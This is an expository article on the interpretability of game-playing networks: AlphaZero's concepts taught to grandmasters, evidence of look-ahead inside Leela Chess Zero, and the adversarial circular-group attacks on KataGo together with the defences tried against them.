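The novelty filter is a rather indirect test of what people know. It compares directions in AlphaZero's activity. A direction can be more common in AlphaZero's games because the program reaches unusual positions, even if a grandmaster would understand those positions at once. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical test because people find it hard to judge novelty and because putting a new idea into words will make it sound like an old one.

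### What four grandmasters learned

The four participants, thanked by name in the preprint, were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each spent two hours on puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then had an hour to study AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without any label or explanation. Finally, they spent two hours on new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the grandmaster's comments didn't give a wrong reason for it.

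| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The published table gives the fourth gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16.

One grandmaster seems to have learned a concept that combines small improvements in the placement of White's pieces with a long-term sacrifice. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking a pawn advance that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. The same sacrifice would lose without the pawn advance. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's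 four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones after it.

Although every grandmaster improved, the evidence that they learned these particular concepts is weak. All four studied AlphaZero's lines, and there was no comparison group that took both tests without the lesson, or after studying random positions as the second student network had. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may only have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. They doubt this matters much for players who already search for unusual ideas, and call the study a proof of concept. They assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with so few puzzles, one test could easily have been harder than the other.

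Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about one time in nine. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But the smallest standard error consistent with their counts is about 0.32. At that value, the average gain is still more than twice the standard error, though much less certain than they suggest.

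The marking also counts only AlphaZero's move as correct. In one drawn position, AlphaZero forced the draw immediately. A grandmaster objected that this was "practically definitely a wrong move", because other moves were just as safe and gave the opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero's moves are chosen for play against an equally strong opponent, which gives no basis for preferring one drawing move to another. A grandmaster who plays a different move in such a position hasn't necessarily missed anything about chess.

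Even where the teaching worked, nobody could say exactly what the grandmasters had learned. Schut and colleagues wrote descriptions of the concepts but warn that these may not fully capture them. They also linked each concept to familiar ones that tended to occur in the same positions, but 29 percent of all possible links were present, so most concepts had many links. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as Redmond described players acquiring intuition. People may therefore be able to learn part of a network's intuition without being able to put it into words.

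### Readable concepts and used concepts

One objection to all of this work is that a concept may be readable in a network without affecting what the network does. For example, a network's last shared layer could hold just two numbers, m for material and i for imbalance, and its value head could compute tanh(0.5m + 0i). A probe could read both numbers perfectly, but changing i would never change the forecast.

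McGrath and colleagues accept that methods like theirs show correlation, not causation. They chose not to assume a causal structure because it might misrepresent how the network works. Their attempt to rebuild the value partly addresses this limitation, since it connects the concepts to an output. This matters for imbalance, which a probe could read in the early layers but which had almost no weight in the value and was no longer readable in the last shared layer. They take this as a sign that imbalance plays no direct part in AlphaZero's judgement, though an early layer could still have used it to compute something else.

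A nonzero weight is less informative. In human games, the side with more material often has more mobility too, so a formula might give weight to mobility when the network uses something correlated with it. To find out whether the network uses mobility, researchers have to change the network's activity and see what happens, as some later did with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

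Schut and colleagues tried a simple version of this. They strengthened a concept by moving the activity z towards the concept's vector v:

new z = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v

They then tested whether AlphaZero's policy solved more puzzles on that theme. It often did, and the gain was largest for the vectors that had most clearly passed the earlier accuracy check. This is better evidence than a probe can provide, because changing the activity changed the policy's choice of move.

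But with α = 0.5 and the chosen β of 0.01, the formula also halves all the original activity, and the vector it adds is only 0.5 percent as long as the original. This halving alone might affect the policy. It is the same for every vector, so it can't easily explain why more accurate vectors helped more, although the puzzles differed from theme to theme.

The test also shows only that strengthening a concept changes AlphaZero's policy, not how much AlphaZero relies on that concept in ordinary play. Schut and colleagues ran it on familiar themes, such as open files and knight outposts, rather than on the vectors behind the grandmasters' puzzles. A vector could pick out positions that teach a grandmaster something valuable even if AlphaZero doesn't use it to choose moves.

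## Leela Chess Zero: the computation behind a single move

To test whether changing a chess network's activity changes its move, researchers have mostly used Leela Chess Zero, or Leela. Anyone can download its networks, and the recent ones keep a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, so researchers have a good idea of where in the network to look.

### One position for each square

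Leela's recent networks are *transformers*, the design behind most language models. Leela processes the board as a sequence of 64 squares, much as a language model processes text as a sequence of words or parts of words. In the network that most of these studies use, each square has a list of 768 numbers, which 15 layers update in turn.

Each layer has two steps. In the *attention* step, every square takes in information from other squares. Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, each with its own 64-by-64 grid of weights that set how much each square takes from every other. (Attention heads are unrelated to the policy and value heads.) In the *feed-forward* step, a small network processes each square's numbers separately.

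The policy head turns each square's final numbers into two lists: a, for the square as the start of a move, and b, for the square as its destination. It scores a move from square s to square t, and converts the scores of all legal moves into probabilities, as follows:

score(s → t) = a(s) · b(t)

P(move) = e^score / (sum of e^score over all legal moves)

A move's score therefore depends directly on only two squares. If a bishop on the far side of the board matters to the move, earlier layers have to bring information about the bishop to one of those squares.

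Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* whether such a network works out future moves or just recognises moves that tend to be good. Leela normally uses tree search, as AlphaZero does, but they switched the search off and took the policy's output from a single pass. A similar Leela network playing this way has reached ratings above 2,600 on Lichess, an online chess site, which is far better than most amateurs but below the best human players. Leela's developers trained the network on the results of an earlier version's searches, so it learned to reproduce in one pass what a search had found. This training could lead it to develop something like look-ahead, but simple rules of thumb also produce many good moves.

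### Patching one square at a time

One of their examples is a puzzle with a single winning move. White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black has to take it with the pawn on h7, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

*Activation patching* needs a second version of the position in which the knight move no longer works. Here the change is on h6. That square has to be empty for a rook on h4 to attack the king on h8, so putting anything there spoils the checkmate. The experiment then goes as follows:

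1. Run the network on the real position and record the probability, p, of the knight move.
2. Run it on the changed position and record the activity at every square in every layer.
3. Run it on the real position again, but at one square in one layer, substitute the activity from the changed position. Let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the knight move, ln(p / (1 − p)), have fallen.

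A large fall means that the network's output depended on the information stored at that square and layer. In the example, h6 matters most in the early layers because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers g6 matters most, because the policy head reads the knight's move from its destination. In the middle layers h4 matters most, although no piece stands there and the knight isn't going there. It matters to the knight's move because the rook will land on h4 two moves later.

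Jenner and colleagues repeated this on about 22,500 puzzles. Patching the third move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55.

They also found that one attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, often passes information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights for a position. Setting only the weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and did far more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 weights.

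Other attention heads follow the way pieces move. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. They reasoned that if the third move is a rook move, the rook heads might help work out what the rook would do from its new square. To test this, they cut the links leading out of that square in the heads matching the type of piece that moved. In 60 percent of the puzzles with longer solutions, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the same links in heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe could also identify the third move's destination in 92 percent of puzzles, compared with 15 percent when the network's parameters were random.

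Patching and cutting, unlike the probe, show that the network's choice depends on this information. But Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzles to make look-ahead likely. They started with 900,000 and kept those that Leela solved but a network with only 390,000 parameters did not. In 83 percent of the remaining puzzles, up from 47 percent before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In the other 17 percent, the effects were weaker, and the single attention weight mattered less than the rest of its head.

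A more modest explanation is that Leela may have learned thousands of patterns that each span several moves, such as a knight sacrifice on g6 when a rook can reach h4. Matching such a pattern would also require information about h4, so patching that square would do damage in either case. The two explanations differ mainly in their predictions for unfamiliar positions, where a general procedure should still work but a stored pattern would not.

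### From the third move to the seventh

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer solutions. Information about the fifth move, the player's third, clearly affected the choice of the first in many kinds of puzzle. Information about the seventh move had only a small effect, and a probe could predict that move only slightly better from the trained network than from a random one. Cruz describes the network as considering up to seven moves ahead, but the seventh seems to be about the limit.

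The results depend heavily on the pattern of moves in the line. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found is most active when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves somewhere else. It does little when the player recaptures on that square. It also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer contributes more in lines that don't.

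The same head responds to this shape at moves one to three, three to five and, less clearly, five to seven. This is some evidence for a reusable procedure, since a network that stored a separate pattern for every sequence would not need to use the same head at each stage. Cruz still concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line in each puzzle. To test for alternative lines, Cruz looked for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent and gave fairly high probability to a particular continuation of each. Out of more than four million puzzles, 609 met these conditions. Patching the destination square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

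This shows that the network has information about both lines. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the policy head's formula raises every other move's probability when one move's score falls. Suppose moves A and B each have a probability of 45 percent, and all other moves share the remaining 10 percent. If patching lowers B's score by 1 and leaves every other score unchanged, A's probability rises to 63 percent, even if the network worked out each line without reference to the other.

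### Correct moves that later layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many positions where Leela looks ahead and finds the winning line but doesn't play the winning move. They studied the same network and adapted a method called the *logit lens* to see which move it would choose if it stopped early. To read layer 8, for example, they set the outputs of all later attention and feed-forward steps to zero, kept the rescaling between steps, and passed the result to the policy head.

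The early answers are real moves of modest quality. In a tournament between players that used different layers, the layer 5 player was rated 993 and the layer 10 player 1,082. Layer 13, the second to last, reached 1,670, and the full network reached 2,268. Until the last few layers, the ranking of the moves is almost unrelated to the final ranking, so the early answers aren't just vaguer versions of the final one.

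The full network solved 88.6 percent of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. It failed some of the others even though an earlier layer had solved them, and Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Based on their percentages, there were about 450, or roughly 40 percent of the network's failures. Among the harder puzzles that Jenner and colleagues' filters select, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the full network solved.

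In one of these, Black can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The network ends up preferring to retreat the queen to c8:

| Layer read | Queen takes on f1 | Queen retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| 8 | 51.8% | 0.02% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The first row calls for caution because the capture is already the top-ranked move after a single layer, long before the layers where anyone has found look-ahead. Early layers tend to rank captures and checks highly, and most of the correct moves in the harder forgotten puzzles are both captures and checks. An early layer can therefore rank the correct move first without any look-ahead.

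For that reason, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching showed the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe predicted the third move's destination in up to 79 percent of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 percent of solved puzzles. In the example, removing the single attention weight that Jenner and colleagues had found reduced the capture's remaining probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent.

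This is good evidence that look-ahead contributes to the lost solutions, though it's less clear that it produces them. In puzzles where look-ahead was present and layer 13 still favoured the correct move, removing the weight displaced that move 29.9 percent of the time. In the rest, either the information took other routes or the move had enough support from simpler considerations.

What overrides the solution seems to be a preference for safety. In 68.3 percent of the harder forgotten puzzles, the network chose a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. To measure the preference at each layer, Sandmann and colleagues calculated how much that layer's chosen moves would change one of Stockfish's scores, such as king safety:

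average change = Σ P(m) · (score after m − score before m)

If the network gives a 70 percent probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30 percent to one that worsens it by 40, the weighted average change is 14 − 12 = +2. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves by this measure. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

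The researchers then pushed the activity at layer 13 in the direction that reduces the effect of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move. The network now chose the correct move in 71.7 percent of the harder forgotten puzzles. On the general set, its success rate rose from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent, a much larger gain than random pushes produced. The push corrected the network's answers to 519 puzzles and made its answers to 129 others wrong.

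But it also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Part of its success must therefore come from making the network favor bolder moves, not just from recovering answers a layer had already found. Bolder moves help in puzzles, which often call for sacrifices. They would probably help less in ordinary games, where the last layers add hundreds of rating points.

Leela was not trained to make these mistakes, either. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on each forgotten puzzle, and it gave the correct move 93.1 percent of its visits on average. They suspect that caution is sensible in the positions Leela trained on and that the network also applies it in rare positions where it is wrong.

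Someone who had correctly identified the look-ahead mechanism, and saw it pointing to the capture on f1, would wrongly expect the network to capture. To predict the retreat, they would also need to know how the final layers weigh that result against everything else. In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution survives the last attention step and the final feed-forward step overturns it, but nobody has yet described how.

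### Replacing the layers with readable features

Jenner and colleagues started with a mechanism they knew how to look for. A *sparse decomposition* instead rewrites everything the network computes in simpler units. These units are needed because a single number inside the network rarely has a single meaning. The network represents more features than it has numbers, so it stores the features as overlapping combinations of numbers.

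Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, decomposed BT4, a larger Leela network with 1,024 numbers per square. They trained a replacement for each of its 15 feed-forward steps, called a *transcoder*. It takes in the same numbers, x, as the original step and approximates its output, y:

z = the 30 largest entries of (W₁x + b₁), with the rest set to zero

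y ≈ W₂z + b₂

The list z has 16,384 entries, called *features*. Through training, each feature can come to represent something, such as "an enemy knight is here". Only 30 are active on any square, and the output is the sum of their contributions. The replacement for an attention step works similarly, with 16,384 very small attention heads that each carry a single number. For each active feature, researchers can see which other squares its value came from.

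Each replacement reproduces more than 60 percent of the variation in the original step's output but still leaves out a fair amount. The attention replacements do worst in the middle layers. These figures are for each step separately, and if all 30 replacements ran in sequence, an error in one would feed into the next. Lin and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using the replacements to find features and testing those features in the original network.

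Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to one thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Features from the feed-forward replacements averaged 4.15, compared with 2.05 for the network's own units. The researchers also tested some features against exact rules they had written. A feature for the player's own pawns matched its rule perfectly. Another, for positions where a check will lead to the loss of a rook or queen, matched its rule 71.5 percent of the times it was active, but it was active in only 11.6 percent of the cases the rule covers, so the rule is probably broader than the feature.

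Even a sparse description of one position can involve up to 57,600 active features, with 30 on each of 64 squares in each of 30 steps. To explain a move, Lin and colleagues remove features one at a time, keep the 200 whose removal changes the move's probability most, and link those that affect each other.

### A checkmate that BT4 nearly misses

BT4 finds the right move in 99.6 percent of mate-in-one puzzles. Lin and colleagues chose a position where it divides most of its probability among three moves. White can checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives that move a probability of only 28.8 percent. It gives 35.8 percent to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1 percent to a queen capture on d7.

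The checkmate works partly because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry this information from d3 to h7. When the researchers cut the link in all three, the checkmate's probability fell from 28.8 to 23.4 percent. They report a fall to 0.7 percent with a stronger intervention, which subtracted twice each feature's contribution. Because this reversed the features instead of removing them, the smaller fall is a better measure of what they normally contribute.

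The network also has to represent that Black's rook on f7 can't defend h7, because a black knight on g7 is in the way. A feature for squares that an enemy rook covers was correctly active on g7 and inactive on h7. When the researchers copied its activity to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the checkmate's probability fell to 9.3 percent, and several later features for queen attacks on h7 switched off completely. This result is convincing because the researchers changed one specific piece of information about the board and the network responded as a chess player would.

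White's own pawn on g2 seems to be part of why BT4 didn't give the checkmate a higher probability, even though the pawn has nothing to do with the mate. Taking the pawn off the board raised the probability to 91.7 percent. Leaving it there and removing only the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6 percent.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes White's position look secure, so the network gives less priority to immediate action. The pawn protects White's queen on h3, and removing the pawn feature weakened another feature that tracks whether a queen is protected in an exchange. To test this link, they pushed against the queen feature directly, but the checkmate gained only 3.6 of the 62 percentage points they were trying to explain. The queen capture on d7 gained 2 points, although removing the pawn feature had reduced it almost to nothing. They also tested a link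 through possible rook checks, which changed the pawn capture on g7 by about 3 of the roughly 35 points to be explained.

The experiment traces the hesitation to one feature on one square, but most of the path from that feature to the move remains unknown. The suggested explanation may be right about part of that path. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some features still have no clear meaning, and that language models couldn't reliably interpret them automatically.

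They also traced BT4's choice in the puzzle with the knight on g6. Features for a rook attack on h4 were active, and a feature in the last layer linked them back to g6. This result agrees with what Jenner and colleagues found in the smaller network, and the tracing method didn't assume it.

For a more general result, they compared the 100 most influential features for each position's two most likely moves. The two moves shared about 13 of these features on average, but only about 3 when the network strongly preferred one move. Removing a feature also had a much larger effect on later features for the same move than on features for the other move. The network seems to compute its preference for each move largely separately, which fits the doubt about whether Cruz's experiment showed a comparison. Some of this separation comes from the policy head, which scores each move using its starting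 and destination squares.

### Does greater depth mean looking further ahead?

The layers may not work as successive steps of calculation, with deeper layers looking at later moves. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, provides some evidence for this from a different network, Maia-3. Maia-3 imitates human players instead of trying to play the best move, and one of its inputs is the rating of the player to imitate. Litman raised this rating from 700 to 2,500 without changing any parameters, and measured how much removing each attention head individually affected the score of a move.

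The average depth of the important heads, weighted by their effects, increased with the rating. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, it rose by 0.52 to 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network. It also rose for quiet moves and even for blunders, so the shift isn't specific to good tactics. The average depth was no greater for checkmates in three than for checkmates in one, which is evidence against the idea that deeper layers handle later moves.

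For knight moves of this kind, one head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two deeper heads contributed four to eight times as much at the highest rating as at the lowest, and together came to account for 30 percent of the total effect. A researcher who studied the network only at a low rating could describe the early head accurately and still miss what matters most at a high one. Litman studied Maia-3, and nobody has shown that the same happens in Leela, which doesn't take a rating as input. But Cruz also found different heads contributing in different kinds of position, so a mechanism found in one set of puzzles may not be the main one elsewhere.

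### Is there a search inside the policy?

Part of the search that AlphaGo's programmers wrote seems to reappear in Leela's policy network. The search follows a line of play to a later position and carries the result back to the first move. In the network, attention heads compute what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet, and another head carries information from that square to the first move's destination. No one designed the network to do this, and it is more than you would expect if you thought of the policy as only choosing which moves deserve attention.

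The network's computation only partly resembles a tree search, which must make the opponent's reply before considering the player's next move. Patching the squares of the opponent's replies had little direct effect in either Jenner's or Cruz's experiments, unless the reply landed on a square that mattered for another reason. In one group of puzzles, Cruz's probes even predicted the opponent's second reply less accurately than the player's move after it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may matter less because they are usually obvious in these puzzles. It is also possible that the network jumps from one of the player's moves to the next without representing the position in between.

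A search can also take longer over a difficult position, as AlphaGo did when its most visited move and its best-rated move differed, while Leela's policy always uses the same 15 layers. AlphaGo combines a prior with evaluations using one line of arithmetic that anyone can check. Leela's policy also has to combine look-ahead and caution into one answer, but it does so inside trained layers, and finding the two parts has not revealed the rule that joins them.

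The forgotten puzzles show what the written search still adds. In the position with the capture on f1, the value head gives Black a 1.4 percent chance of winning, so it misses the checkmate, just as the policy does. When the network evaluates the position after the capture, the figure is 99.8 percent, compared with 0.3 percent after the queen's retreat to c8. In 97 percent of the harder forgotten puzzles, the value head likewise rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the policy chose. A program that tried both moves and kept the one with the better forecast would solve those puzzles.

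## KataGo's failure on circular groups

In 2022, researchers found a way to beat KataGo that a human beginner might well have stopped. KataGo's outputs have unusually clear roles. The policy, the chance of winning, the final score and the owner of each point all have exact definitions, and amateurs and professionals have used the program to study Go since 2019. If knowing what every part is for were enough to foresee a failure, someone should have foreseen this one.

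### A ring of stones

The *liberties* of a group of stones are the empty points that an opponent must fill to capture it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, is normally safe for good, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

Most groups branch like a tree, but the stones in a *circular group* form a closed ring, usually with some enemy stones trapped inside. If the opponent builds a wall around the outside, the ring is caught between the wall and the stones in the middle, and it can run out of liberties. Its owner can usually escape by capturing the stones in the middle in time. But the ring looks secure because the trapped stones seem dead, and KataGo tends to evaluate it as safe and play elsewhere.

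*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes one such game in detail. KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent before move 10. At move 20, White began a small square group that a strong player would normally consider dead, and KataGo later formed a ring around it. Starting at move 74, White took more than a hundred moves to build a wall around the ring. The ring became impossible to save after White's move 189. Until then, KataGo could have saved it and won by a huge margin with a move that someone who had played for a few months might find.

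### Training an opponent to beat one program

White in that game was a program that Wang and colleagues had trained only to beat KataGo. The program used much the same methods as KataGo, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own turns. When its search reached a position where KataGo would move, it used KataGo's policy network to choose the reply. It could query that network but not read its parameters.

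A network with random parameters would lose every game to a strong program and learn little from the losses. The new program therefore first played against an early version of KataGo with no search. Whenever it was winning often enough, the researchers switched its opponent to a later version of KataGo or let KataGo search more.

The researchers' first attempt exposed a different fault. Their program got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo's territory still had enemy stones in it. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, that territory earned no points. After its last move in these games, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, but one move later it lost by about 86. The researchers added a rule to KataGo against early passing, and the first program then lost every game. They trained a new program against the corrected KataGo,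 and it learned to attack circular groups.

These are its results against KataGo without the passing rule. It used 600 visits per move itself.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | KataGo's losses |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than any human player, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacking program took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The attacking program ranked among the beginners on the KGS server after more than 2,300 games, and it lost to one of the researchers, a novice.

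Two other programs that learned by self-play share the weakness. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1 percent of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the attacker was predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponents' replies.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, then learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo, then the strongest program on KGS, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they were searching 100,000 visits per move. People could understand the strategy well enough to use it, even though nobody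 could explain what inside the network made it work.

### A forecast that changes too late

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the opponent captured the circular group. AlphaGo's estimate also fell late in game 4 against Lee Sedol, but from a much lower level.

To measure the delay, Wang and colleagues found the last move in each game at which KataGo could still have won. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves later in 25 games at 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves later in 25 games at ten million visits. In one of Pelrine's games, the ring was beyond saving by move 189, but the program didn't resign until move 237. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says KataGo still predicts a win with high confidence many moves after it has irreversibly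 lost.

Before the last chance to save the ring, KataGo's high forecast of winning is harder to call wrong, because KataGo would have won with correct play, but it was a poor prediction of how KataGo would actually play. In self-play, both sides misjudge rings in the same way, so KataGo seldom had to defend a ring against an opponent that could attack it effectively. The attacking program's forecasts changed much more gradually, perhaps because it had trained on games in which KataGo lost the ring.

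More search helped KataGo, but not reliably. The researchers took ten positions from games against an earlier version of the attacker. In each, KataGo had its last chance to win and had played the wrong move at 1,600 visits. With 5,000 visits it chose a winning move in two of them, with 50,000 in five, and with 500,000 in eight. The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

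A search that looks only a few moves ahead mostly repeats the network's mistake. The search has to follow the right line nearly to the capture to correct it. The attacker had trained against opponents that used up to 131,072 visits, and the researchers think it learned to set traps that take longer to close.

### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the misjudgement inside KataGo, using pairs of nearly identical positions. In each pair, one position had a complete ring, and in the other they had broken it by changing the colour of a stone or two or moving one stone a single point. These changes left the best move and the safety of every group the same, but they could alter KataGo's evaluation dramatically.

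Each layer of this network holds 256 board-sized grids of numbers, called channels. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the complete ring and the broken one. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared KataGo with a later version that had trained on rings. When they changed a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, those channels showed nothing unusual.

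This narrows down where to look, but it doesn't explain the error. The two versions of KataGo already differed noticeably by about layer 21, so the channels at layer 26 may only be passing on an earlier mistake. The researchers compared activity without changing it. Activation patching, which Jenner and colleagues used on Leela, could test whether copying those channels' activity from the broken ring into the complete one corrects the forecast.

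The best-known explanation is a conjecture by KataGo's creator, David Wu, in the forum discussion *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, so most of its layers pass information only between neighbouring points. Wu suggests that it counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. In a chain of stones with four liberties, the totals from the two directions add up to four. A ring with four liberties has no ends, so the network can count the same liberties again on each lap, reaching eight after two laps and twelve after three. It would then credit the ring with far more liberties than it has.

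To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already included. Wu estimated that large rings in real danger occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training does little to teach the network this harder method. Wu was more than 70 percent confident that this explanation was broadly right, and pointed out that breaking a ring usually removes the error even if the stones inside stay surrounded. Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo also badly misjudged rings in Wu's tests.

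Wu didn't know whether a transformer would have the same problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training one through self-play. Because a transformer's attention steps reach the whole board, it doesn't need to relay totals from stone to stone. Their transformer won two of three games against professionals, but it still misjudged rings. In a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black was winning, it estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 percent on average. After the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate was 1.7 percent.

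This is evidence against convolution as the cause, though Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better. It is consistent with the other half of Wu's explanation, that rings are too rare in training. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that people are still not entirely sure of the cause and describes another shortcut that fails on rings. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by counting how many of its four diagonal points the opponent holds. In a ring, two eyes that fail this test can still keep the group alive.

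Testing these ideas would require finding out how a network counts liberties or eyes. In the forum discussion, Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's policy network, mentioned a team that had looked at a problem related to liberty counting but hadn't got very far. The discussion of *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* includes a suggestion to start with eyes, because the network only needs to count to two.

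### Three defences

From December 2022, Wu had KataGo start about 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with rings, many of them chosen by hand. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 6 percent of its games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 against KataGo with search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 percent at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

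Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they alternated between training an attacker against KataGo and training KataGo against that attacker, for nine rounds. The other was the transformer. For each defended program they then trained new attackers or gave existing ones more training:

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
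| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. It makes this mistake even though the network's inputs mark moves that the rule forbids.

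Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on. The May 2024 network had trained on positions from both attacks on its predecessor, and it cut the earlier ring attacker's win rate from 65 to 3 percent and the gift attacker's from 91 percent to zero, but it then lost to an attack that used a larger ring. People can see that all the ring attacks are basically the same, and anyone who can stop one can almost certainly stop the others, but the networks didn't generalise in this way.

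The defences did make attacks harder. The separate attacker that won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096, although the last attacker from the nine rounds did much better at high visit counts. Pelrine also beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt, by imitating the larger ring. He found the transformer the easiest to beat.

Since changing the type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. This is a problem for David Silver's remedy for AlphaGo's delusions, which was more self-play. In self-play, a program can't learn much from positions it rarely reaches or from mistakes its opponent can't punish. The transformer became more vulnerable to the original attacker as self-play made it stronger.

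Mixing convolutional and transformer layers may help a little. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) found that such a network evaluated circular groups better than a purely convolutional one. Tseng and colleagues describe the mixed network as more robust but still vulnerable.

The newest KataGo network in their tests is from May 2024, and KataGo began releasing larger ones that month. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that as a research problem "the issue is still unsolved". Rings vary in size, eyes, liberties and the groups they are fighting, so there are too many combinations to add by hand. A program can therefore judge nearly all known positions correctly and still lose to an opponent trained to find the exceptions.

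### Finding the fault and foreseeing it

On one reading, modular design made this failure easier to diagnose and fix. KataGo's forecast is separate from its choice of move, so researchers could see that it was evaluating a lost position as won. They could switch off the search, change a single stone, and see the network's evaluation change, which showed that the error didn't start in the search. Wu could then add training positions without rewriting the search, and the original attack stopped working. If KataGo had produced only moves, its losses would have been much harder to diagnose.

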